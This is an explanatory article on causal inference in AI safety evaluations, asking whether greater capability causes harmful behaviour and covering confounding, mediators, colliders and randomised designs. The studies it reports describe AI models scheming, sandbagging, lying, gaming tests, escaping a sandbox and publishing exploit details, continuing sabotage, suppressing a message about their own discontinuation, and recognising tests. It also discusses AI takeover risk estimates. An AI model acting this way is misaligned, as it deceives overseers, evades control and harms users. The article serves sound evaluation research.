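# Estimating whether capability causes harmful behaviour in AI evaluations

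## What would it mean for capability to cause harmful behaviour?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves harmfully, for instance by deceiving a user, sabotaging work or taking an action that nobody authorised. In some of these tests, more capable models score worse. Capability itself may be the cause, in which case making a model more capable also makes it more dangerous. Or something else, such as the way developers train their strongest models, may produce both the capability and the harmful behaviour. Deciding between these explanations is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if someone changed one thing and left everything else the same.

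### How a safety evaluation works

Most of the models in these tests are large language models. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training and which stay fixed afterwards. The evaluator gives the model a prompt, a text that describes a situation and a task, and the model produces its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random. The sampling seed is the number that starts this random process, so the same model with the same prompt can behave differently under another seed. Many evaluations also provide tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and software (a "scaffold" or "harness") that runs the model's commands and returns the results. A model equipped in this way is called an agent.

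A run is one attempt at one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and separates the transcript, the complete record of the run, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed computer check or another language model, then scores the transcript or the outcome. Runs vary, so a single run reveals little and evaluators average over many. For example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

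*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines these parts in a simulated world where a language model plays a criminal. The prompt assigns the role and a crime, such as a theft or a prison break. On each turn the model proposes an action, a second model judges how likely the action is to work, and a third updates the world, including the guards and police who try to stop the crime. Eight models each played 40 tasks under three seeds, for 120 runs per model with the main judge. Tang and colleagues used the transcripts to compute how often a model's actions avoided failure and an "over-harm rate", the share of runs in which the model used more force or destruction than the crime required. These measures can vary separately, since a model could use unnecessary violence in a theft whether or not its actions succeeded.

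### Capability, propensity and harm

The two scores in *VirtualCrime* correspond roughly to capability and propensity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is a behavioural tendency, meaning how likely the model is to do something it can do. For example, a model may know how to guide somebody through developing a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. When people call one model more capable than another without naming a task, they mean its general ability, which is its success across many kinds of task.

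Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the contrast mathematically. In a standard model from educational testing, the probability of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

θ is the model's capability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them. With a = 1, a model one unit below the difficulty succeeds 27% of the time, a model exactly at it 50%, and a model one unit above it 73%. More capability never lowers the chance of success. More of a propensity can, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give propensities an "ideal band" instead. They illustrate it with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and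 a reckless one chooses the 1% chance of $500, so both do worse on average. Capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone, which is a reason to treat them separately.

Safety evaluations score harmful behaviour, which can be attempted or completed. An agent that tries to delete a protected file but is blocked has attempted harm without completing it. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases under one kind of pressure and completed violations in 41%. These rates come from different experimental conditions, so dividing one by the other does not give the chance that an attempt succeeds. The gap is still large enough that a judge who looks only at completed harm could miss many attempts.

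### Three claims that sound alike

"Capability causes harmful behaviour" can mean that capability makes a harmful act possible. An agent that cannot find a security flaw cannot exploit one, whatever its inclinations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, rests on the same point: a model must attempt the harmful action, and the action must succeed. As a formula,

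P(completed harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Capability can raise the last term and leave the attempts alone. With invented numbers:

| | Runs with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Runs with completed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Stronger model, same propensity | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Stronger model, half the propensity | 10% | 80% | 8% |

Completed harm rises from 6% to 16%, although the stronger model is no more likely to attempt harm. In the last row, completed harm rises even though the stronger model attempts harm half as often as the weaker one.

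Something close to this pattern appears in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents that act in the physical world. No model refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode, yet the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe state rose with the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 72.22% at the low setting to 75.00% at medium and 94.29% at high. Because the refusal rate stayed at zero, better execution is a natural explanation. But attempts may have risen too, because some of the attacks hid instructions in emails or vendor updates, and a model can fail to act on a hidden instruction without refusing anything. The samples may also have been small, since the three percentages match 26 of 36, 27 of 36 and 33 of 35.

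A model may be too weak to attempt a harmful action, not just too weak to succeed at it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), on agents that operate phones, sorts every safety-critical moment into a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action. Imagine 100 such moments. A weak agent acts safely in 20, acts unsafely in 20 and takes no useful action in 60. A stronger one acts safely in 60 and unsafely in 40. Unsafe actions have doubled, and an evaluator who counts everything else as harmless would report a fall in safety from 80% to 60%. But if we leave out the moments with no useful action, the safe share rose from 50% to 60%. An attempt rate therefore measures propensity alone only if the model was able to make the attempt.

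A stronger claim is that capability makes a model more likely to choose a harmful act it could already carry out. A model that can foresee that a lie will go undetected might lie where a weaker model would not consider it, even though both can write the false sentence. If this is right, the attempt rate should rise with capability even on tasks that are easy for both models.

Training may also change both capability and behaviour, in which case the two can move together and neither need cause the other. Developers raise ability through training, and what they reward can directly teach bad habits. The *Alignment Risk Update* gives the example of a model that learns during training to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and then does the same for real users. It also mentions the theoretical possibility that rewards for long-range planning could generalise to seeking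 power. Behaviour can also change without any gain in ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies "emergent misalignment", in which further training on a narrow task (fine-tuning) leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model on insecure code, and it then gave violent advice on unrelated subjects.

### Reasons to expect an effect, and reasons not to

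Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* describes several mechanisms. It argues that models with stronger reasoning that humans cannot read are more likely to end up deceiving and working against their developers without anyone noticing. It also argues that people will use capable models more and give them more access, and that these models are more likely to succeed if they try to cause harm. Its rough guesses are that, without special precautions, the combined risk would be as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover for systems that triple the pace of AI research, about 5% for systems that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for systems that only just automate it fully. These mechanisms involve different claims, though. Increased use creates more opportunities for harm in the world, but an evaluation that gives every model the same tasks cannot measure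 this effect. Part of the argument about deception concerns the training methods that will produce future capability, which makes it a claim about a common cause of capability and deception.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview best fits the claim about possibility. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. Yet Anthropic reports in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release, that every version it used looked less risky than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on all assessments that isolate propensity. Anthropic attributes the added risk to the model's greater capability and the new uses it allows. Reckless actions had become rarer but more damaging. The Institute for Security and Technology's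 *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison to mountaineering, in which a careful, seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice.

This is a developer's judgement of its own product. The automated behavioural tests behind it were poor at reproducing the long sessions in which the worst incidents occurred, and the developer found those incidents only by monitoring internal use. Although the model's propensity for harmful behaviour was lower on average than its predecessors', it was more than twice as likely as they were to continue sabotage when evaluators started it partway through a transcript in which the sabotage had already begun.

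Other evidence for an effect comes from patterns across models. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) finds that attacks succeeded more often against models that produced better plans, articles and code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) states that unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow, which suggests a connection with scale but no fixed direction.

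By contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how models behave under pressure, concludes that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. In some comparisons, more capable models behave better. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable recent Opus and Mythos models, where "alignment" means roughly how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends. Newer models are not always better aligned, however. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview, though ahead of most earlier Claude models. Greater capability could plausibly reduce harmful behaviour, since a more capable model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But Anthropic also trains its models for safety, and a comparison between models that differ in both capability and safety training cannot show which of these changed their behaviour.

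### Potential outcomes and causal diagrams

Statisticians make such claims exact with potential outcomes. Take a case, which may be a model or a single run. Let C stand for its capability and Y for its harm score, 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Y(c) is the score that the case would have if someone set its capability to the level c. For a high level c1 and a low level c0, the effect of capability in that case is Y(c1) − Y(c0). Nobody can observe both terms, because a case has only one level of capability at a time. A study can at best estimate an average over many cases:

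E[Y(c1) − Y(c0)],

where E means the average. This is the estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, use the same notation for choices that developers make, such as a change of prompt template or of training data.

Suppose that among 100 cases, harm would occur in 30 at high capability and in 20 at low capability. The average effect is 10 percentage points, but a positive average does not mean that higher capability makes every case worse. Harm could occur at both levels in 15 cases, only at high capability in 15, and only at low capability in 5. In one of those 5, for example, a less capable agent might accidentally delete a file while tidying a disk, where a more capable agent would not. The effect also depends on the choice of Y. In the table above, moving from the weaker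 model to the stronger one with the same propensity increases completed harm by 10 percentage points but does not change attempted harm.

A causal diagram shows which variables affect which. The basic one for this problem has four:

Z → C → Y

U → C and U → Y

The arrow from C to Y is the effect of capability on harm. U is a confounder, a common cause of both. When the cases are models, training is an obvious candidate for U. When they are runs, U might be the difficulty or wording of the task. Confounders can even reverse the sign of a comparison. For example, Frauen and colleagues describe a service that sends harder questions to a larger model, which makes its logged results look worse than the smaller model's. Z is a condition that the evaluator assigns at random, such as whether the prompt contains a hint that makes the task easier.

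The arrows missing from the diagram matter as much as the ones in it. No arrow runs from U to Z because a random draw decides whether the hint is given, so nothing about the model or task can influence it. No arrow runs directly from Z to Y because we assume that the hint affects harm only through capability, which randomisation does not guarantee. A variable that meets both requirements and also affects capability can serve as an instrument. *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) recommends explicit diagrams because a researcher who draws one has to commit to assumptions that others can dispute.

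Diagrams also help distinguish attempts from completed harm. If capability leads to more attempts, and attempts lead to completed harm, then the attempt is a mediator, a step between cause and effect. A researcher who compares only runs that contain an attempt will learn something about how often attempts succeed, but will miss any effect capability has by making attempts more common. Leeb and colleagues warn against holding a mediator constant when estimating the total effect.

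### The model and the run

When the case is a model, C is general ability, and the estimand is the average change in a model's harm rate if that model were more able. Developers and regulators usually want this quantity because they have to decide about the next model. When the case is a run, the model stays the same and C is run-level competence, meaning how well the model performs in that run, with its particular prompt, tools and seed. The estimand is then the average change in harm if the same model had performed better in the same run. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between "competence", which is having a capability, and "performance", which is displaying it successfully. Run-level competence is closer to "performance" in that framework.

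A prompt can help a model use an ability it already has, or supply information it lacks, but it does not change the model's weights. Randomising prompts can therefore change only run-level competence, so this method can estimate only a run-level effect.

An invented example shows how far effects at the two levels can differ. A model attempts a certain sabotage in 10% of runs, and 30% of its attempts succeed. A technical hint raises the success rate to 60% without changing how often the model makes an attempt. Completed sabotage rises from 3% of runs to 6%, a run-level effect of 3 percentage points. The developer then trains a successor that reaches the 60% success rate without a hint. If the successor attempts sabotage as often as the original model, it completes sabotage in 6% of runs. If training halved the attempt rate, the figure is 3%, the same as for the original model without the hint.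 If training doubled the attempt rate, it is 12%. The run-level estimate is correct for the original model in all three scenarios, but it is not enough to predict the successor's rate of completed sabotage.

Attempts can also vary within one model. *Propensity Inference* (2026) altered the environment in which language models act, while keeping their weights fixed, and found that conflicts of goals and threats to the model increased unsanctioned behaviour. A run-level study can therefore detect changes in what a model chooses as well as in what it achieves, but only changes that a situation can cause. Applying its result to a more capable model requires the further assumption that competence affects harm in the same way whether it comes from a prompt or from training.

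### Different ways to raise capability

The notation Y(c) treats "set capability to c" as one intervention, although an evaluator can raise a success rate from 40% to 60% by training the model further, giving it a tool or letting it reason for longer. Further training changes the weights and may alter propensities as well as skill. A tool expands the actions available to an agent. With a command line, for example, an agent can delete files that it could otherwise only write about. Longer reasoning allows more planning and may also help the model identify a plan as harmful.

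If the tool, the longer budget and the training each raised success by 20 points, but the tool added 8 points of completed harm, the longer budget 4 and the training 1, then a 20-point gain in capability would have no single effect on harm. A study that used the tool in half of its cases and the longer budget in the other half would report 6 points, which is not the effect of either method. Statisticians call these methods different versions of a treatment. The remedy is to include the version in the estimand, as Y(c, v), where v is the method that brought capability to the level c, and to report the effect for that method.

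Even "more training" can mean different interventions. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls with the same prompts, settings and seed, but with well-behaved answers instead of bad ones. The controls showed almost no susceptibility to misalignment. The amount, subject and format of training matched within each pair, and the resulting behaviour depended on which answers the model had learned to give.

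## Why can comparisons between models not settle the question?

Most of the evidence on capability and harmful behaviour comes from comparing existing models. Researchers score each model for capability, meaning general ability, and for harmful behaviour, then look for a pattern. They do not control how capable each model is, so the models also differ in who trained them, how and when. Any of these differences could produce the pattern.

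### What the comparisons found

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (2025) reports tests of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge, for example by deliberately underperforming on a test. In one setting the prompt stated a goal and added that nothing else mattered, and in another it stated only the goal. More capable models schemed more on average in both settings, but the results varied widely between tasks. Some of the more capable models schemed significantly more than an older model on one task and significantly less on another.

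Apollo Research also cautions that these scores mix capability with propensity. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the second may be just as able to scheme but less inclined to.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from ignorance. They gave each model a prompt that created a reason to say something false, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believed. They counted a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, they compared the results with training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which is a rough stand-in for capability. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (0.87) but less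 honest (about −0.60).

Some of that second correlation arises because small models often have no stable belief to contradict. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lied in 15.4% of cases, was explicitly honest in 15.9%, and evaded the question or had no consistent belief in the other 69%. The largest lied in 49.2% and was honest in 23.2%, leaving 28%. When Ren and colleagues removed the cases without a belief, the correlation between compute and honesty was weaker but still negative. When they also used a stricter score, which counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts, they found no correlation.

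Xu, Yu and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *DECEPEVAL* that the relation between capability and deception depends on the task. They gave nine models 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that added a temptation to deceive, such as a reward or a gap in the checks. For each type of task, they took capability scores from a separate benchmark. When models had to report the results of using tools, the more capable ones generally deceived less under temptation. In coding, more capable models showed a weak tendency to deceive more. In long tasks, many models deceived in nearly every run with a temptation, so any effect of capability would have been hard to see.

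Xu and colleagues also found large gaps in deception rates between models of similar capability. GLM 5.3-Flash deceived in 94% of the tempted runs and GPT 5.6-Sol in 48%, though the two had similar scores on the capability benchmark for long tasks. Measured capability therefore cannot explain the 46-point gap between them.

The overall correlation also changes with the set of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation between safety and scores on two knowledge tests was −0.44 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, meaning that models with higher scores tended to behave worse. It was +0.07 among 19 models added later, and −0.16 among all 40. The samples are too small to establish that the relation really changed. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of about +0.10 between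 general capability and safety. An evaluator could therefore find support for a positive or a negative relation, depending on the benchmark and the models.

### How differences between developers create a correlation

Suppose that two developers have each released three models:

| Developer | Capability scores | Harm rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 20%, 18%, 16% |
| B | 60, 70, 80 | 40%, 38%, 36% |

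For each developer, harm falls by 2 points whenever capability rises by 10, a slope of −0.2. But a line fitted through all six models slopes upwards. The average capability is 60 and the average harm rate 28%. The slope is the sum of the products of each model's two distances from these averages, divided by the sum of the squared capability distances:

520 / 1,000 = +0.52.

An evaluator who ignored which developer made each model would predict 5.2 points more harm from a 10-point gain in capability, but among each developer's own models the same gain goes with 2 points less harm.

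The reversal comes from the gap between the developers. B's average model is 20 points more capable than A's and 20 points more harmful, so a line through the two averages has a slope of 1. Of the variation in capability, 60% lies between the developers and 40% within them, and the pooled slope is the average of the two slopes with those weights:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.52.

Developers A and B each have a model with a capability score of 60. A's model does harm in 16% of runs and B's in 40%. Something about B raises the rate of harm by 24 percentage points at any given level of capability, and B also builds the more capable models.

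When a trend across groups disappears or reverses within each group, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found an example in a study of how far models rely on the reasoning they write out. A model's confidence and its reliance on that reasoning had a correlation of −0.97 across languages, but only −0.01 across questions in the same language. Something that varies between languages, such as how much the model knows in each, therefore probably causes the first correlation.

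### Safety training, base models and release dates

The most obvious difference between developers is in post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned to predict text learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Apollo Research had a rare chance to see its influence because Anthropic let it test both an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 (a copy saved during development) and the released version. When the prompt did not strongly push the model towards a goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the checkpoint. When it did, the two did not differ significantly. Apollo Research did not know how Anthropic had trained the checkpoint, and the two versions may also have differed in ability. Still, the result shows how much a scheming rate can change between two versions of the same model.

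Wang and colleagues estimated how much the developer matters after accounting for capability. They ranked the models by safety, adjusted the ranks for the knowledge scores, and measured how strongly the remaining variation was associated with the developer. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the result was 0.34 for blackmail and leaking and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. These are also associations, and a knowledge test may miss the abilities that matter to an agent. But they are what we would expect if developers' choices affect safety independently of knowledge.

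A developer can also start from somebody else's base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been post-trained. Many public models descend from a few bases, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Models with the same base share that base's training data, which can affect both what they can do and how they tend to behave.

Release date is a confounder because newer models tend to be more capable and also receive newer safety training. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) started models partway through transcripts that already contained misaligned actions and measured how often they declined to continue. Release date predicted the result better than size did. Claude 4.5 Haiku avoided further misaligned actions in about 91% of cases, while the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in about 76%. The paper suggests more recent safety training as the likely reason. Comparisons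 between models will therefore attribute to capability any benefits of improved safety training, as well as any bad habits, such as cheating on tests, that newer training methods teach.

### Why adjusting for evaluation awareness is risky

Evaluators usually adjust for a confounder by comparing only models or runs in which it has the same value. They might adjust for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A capable model could then look safe only because it is good at spotting tests. But if capability itself raises awareness, then awareness is a mediator between capability and harm rather than a confounder, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

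Suppose a weak model recognises the test in 20% of runs and a strong one in 60%. Both do harm in 10% of the runs in which they recognise the test and in 30% of the others. The weak model's harm rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%, and the strong model's is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. Capability lowers harm in this evaluation by 8 percentage points, but an evaluator who adjusts for whether the model recognised the test will find no effect.

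Someone who cares about ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, may prefer that second answer. It addresses a different estimand, though, namely the effect of capability with awareness held fixed. Estimating it requires the further assumption that awareness and harm have no common cause which the evaluator has failed to measure. Post-training probably violates this assumption, as in the following invented set of four models:

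| Capability | Safety training | Awareness | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Light | Low | 30% |
| Low | Heavy | Medium | 10% |
| High | Light | Medium | 30% |
| High | Heavy | High | 10% |

In this example, only safety training affects harm. The low-capability and high-capability models both do harm in 20% of runs on average, so the simple comparison correctly finds no effect of capability. But of the two models with medium awareness, the more capable one does harm in 30% of runs and the less capable one in 10%, an apparent effect of +20 points. Adjusting for awareness created this effect, because a less capable model can match a more capable one's awareness only if it has had more safety training. Statisticians call awareness a collider here because capability and safety training both influence it.

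How serious this problem is depends on how strongly capability raises evaluation awareness, which researchers disagree about. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that awareness follows a power law in model size across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models in three families and did not find a power law. In two of the families, the measured signal either fluctuated or fell as models grew.

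*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that awareness rises weakly with model size and that post-training influences it more. It scored how well models distinguish tests from real use on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the score, while instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. This is close to the situation in the table, where both capability and training affect awareness.

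Awareness of being tested is also hard to measure. Apollo Research found that models mentioned being tested, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of cases, but Apollo could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's models. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down.

### Comparing models within a family

Comparing models from one developer removes the effect of anything those models all share. In the two-developer example, this recovers the slope of −0.2. Results from real model families are less consistent. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights in concrete situations, found almost no change in safety within the Claude and Gemini families. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on safety.

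*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's larger Pro models with its smaller Flash models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In generation 2.5, the Pro model was more sycophantic, with an average score of 1.94 against Flash's 1.71. In generation 3.0, the Pro model was less sycophantic, with 1.46 against 1.53. The paper suggests that Google may have changed its training method between the generations, but this could not be confirmed. Xu and colleagues' results for Claude reverse between tasks. Deception under temptation fell from 67% in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 36% in the more capable Claude Opus 5 in tool use, but rose from 28% to 64% in coding.

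These comparisons work only if a developer trains all its models the same way. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges this when it compares different sizes of gpt-oss and Qwen3.6, describing training as "presumed constant" within each family. It concludes that larger models are not consistently safer or less safe. One of the Qwen models is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check whether its training matched the others'.

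If the presumption is wrong, the slope within a family can have the wrong sign too. Suppose developer A improves its safety training with every release, and each improvement cuts harm by 3 points. Each release also adds 10 points of capability, which raise harm by 1 point. Harm then falls by 2 points per release, as in the table of the two developers. The slope within the family is −0.2 points of harm per point of capability, although the effect of capability is +0.1.

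### Adjusting for the base model

Public models allow a closer comparison, between models that different people have fine-tuned from the same base. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common cause of all its descendants' capabilities. It uses the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard to look for a small number of underlying capabilities and the causal links between them. The links must be the same for every base, but their strength may vary. The result is a causal chain from general problem-solving to instruction-following to advanced mathematics.

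Jin and colleagues also did their own instruction-following fine-tuning on some base models. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 23% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B. The same kind of training can affect base models differently, so an average across them may not describe any of them.

The method has not answered the question about harm, because all six benchmarks measure capability. The causal chain also rests on only four base models, all from the Llama and Qwen families. Jin and colleagues got the best fit when they left out a fifth base model, and the relations they found fitted some other base models poorly.

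Adding a harm score would not be enough, because models with the same base differ in how people fine-tuned them, and fine-tuning can change propensities as well as skill. Holding the base constant removes one confounder but not this one. It also removes much of the variation that matters most for forecasting. Jin and colleagues found that general problem-solving depends mainly on the compute spent on the base model and improves only modestly afterwards, so comparing models built on one base gives little information about what a much larger base would do.

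### Using a common capability factor

Capability is hard to measure, and a single benchmark may reflect a narrow skill. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential way to combine many benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They arranged the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and put every column on the same scale. They calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, and used each model's value on this sum as its capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among the 26 chat-tuned models.

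The team then correlated this score with safety benchmarks, scored so that higher numbers meant safer models. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they avoid common misconceptions. It was −0.67 for sycophancy and −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which an agent can seek power and do harm. The team was mainly concerned that a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The results also suggest that more capable models know more about good behaviour without necessarily behaving better.

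*The MASK Benchmark* later separated honesty from accuracy because tests such as TruthfulQA mostly measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues reran safety tests for agents on newer models and found a similar difference between recognising unsafe behaviour and avoiding it. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.71 and 0.49 with the ability to tell safe from unsafe behaviour in stored transcripts, but their combined score correlated negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaking among the models from 2024 and 2025.

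A common factor improves the measurement of capability but does not control for confounders. In the two-developer example, the capability scores contained no error, yet the pooled slope had the wrong sign. The factor may also measure different things in different models. Jin and colleagues found that the main patterns in benchmark scores were nearly the same for descendants of five common base models but clearly different for descendants of three others.

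### How few independent cases there are

A study of many models may contain only a few independent cases. The 27 models in the MASK correlation came from five families, and Xu and colleagues' nine models came from five developers. Wang and colleagues' largest panel had 41 models from 12 organisations. Only six of those organisations had the four or more models needed to calculate a correlation within the organisation, and the correlation was positive in some and negative in others.

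A standard formula shows what this costs. If N models fall into equal groups of m, and r is the correlation between the harm rates of two models in the same group, then for estimating an average harm rate they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. With 27 models in five groups, m is 5.4. If r were 0.5, the 27 models would be worth about 8.

Wang and colleagues' own results illustrate the danger. In their first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe behaviour as safe also tended to be more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with the full set, leaving out one organisation's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending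 on the organisation.

With so few developers, an evaluator cannot adjust for everything that distinguishes them. Five developers provide only five combinations of training data, safety methods and release schedules, so a regression that adjusted for all of these would have almost no information left to estimate the effect of capability. More models from the same developers would make each developer's average more precise, but the evaluator still could not tell which difference between developers causes the harm.

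## What does randomising the conditions of an evaluation establish by itself?

Evaluators don't control how a developer trains a model, but they choose what each run contains. If they randomly assign whether a run contains a hint, a threat or a warning, the runs with and without it will be alike on average in every other respect. A difference in harmful behaviour between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, is then an effect of what the evaluator assigned, but it doesn't establish that capability has an effect.

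### The effect of assignment

Let Z be 1 if the evaluator puts a hint in the run and 0 if not. In the notation of potential outcomes, the effect of assignment on harm is

E[Y(Z=1) − Y(Z=0)] = E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0].

The right side contains only averages that the evaluator can calculate. It equals the left side because the random draw makes each group a fair sample of all the runs.

Suppose harm occurs in 180 of 1,000 runs with the hint and in 120 of 1,000 without it. The effect of assignment is 6 percentage points. The hint may have raised run-level competence and so made harm easier to achieve. It may also have mentioned a weakness that the agent would not otherwise have looked for, or made the scenario look like a test. Competence could account for all 6 points, for none of them, or even for 9 if suspicion of a test lowered the harm rate by 3. The counts would be the same in all three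 cases, so the evaluator cannot attribute the 6 points to competence without assuming that the hint affects harm only through competence (the exclusion restriction).

### Twelve factors at once

The UK AI Security Institute used random assignment in *Propensity Inference*, a study of 23 models in 11 environments. In each environment, an AI agent does office work and has an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", which means acting against norms or human intentions. In one environment, the agent selects the Slack messages that a chief executive should read, and one message recommends discontinuing the agent. If the agent suppresses that message, the run counts as unsanctioned.

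The researchers varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic because these affect whether the behaviour would serve the agent's goals. Examples are a conflict between the agent's goals and the humans' goals, a threat to replace the agent, and human review of its actions. The other six, which they called non-strategic, include instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, the amount of irrelevant material and the scenario's date.

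For each run, the researchers drew the value of every factor separately. Statisticians call this a factorial design. Almost every run helps to estimate the effect of every factor, whereas 12 separate experiments would have had to split the 628,653 runs. Goal conflict had a 75% chance of appearing and human review a 25% chance. Because the draws were independent, review was about as common in runs with a conflict as in runs without one, so it could not distort the comparison between them.

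To estimate the effects, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)))).

Here b sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular environment, and c₁(F₁) is the amount that the first factor adds at its current value. The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a rate of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, which changes the rate by different amounts depending on where it starts:

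| Rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 95% |

The researchers prefer odds ratios to differences in rates because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

The regression assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. Even if this assumption is false, random assignment means that the plain difference in rates between runs with and without goal conflict estimates the average effect of conflict over the experiment's mix of conditions. A different mix could give a different average. In this experiment, 89% of draws gave the agent an explicit goal.

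Missing runs can bias a randomised comparison if some conditions or behaviours make a run more likely to crash. About 6% of runs failed. More than 95% of the errors came from external infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch a model's key, and tended to occur in bursts, so they probably did not affect some conditions more than others.

### What changed the models' behaviour

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that strategic and non-strategic factors mattered about equally. The researchers measured how much each group of factors improved the regression's fit, averaging the improvement from adding it before the other group and from adding it after. In most of the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for 30% to 70% of the improvement. The paper acknowledges that this split depends partly on which factors the researchers chose to test.

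Explicit goals and goal conflict had the largest effects among the strategic factors, with odds ratios of roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. When either factor had a significant effect on a model in an environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions not to misbehave, and instructions to act independently or to consult humans, also had large effects.

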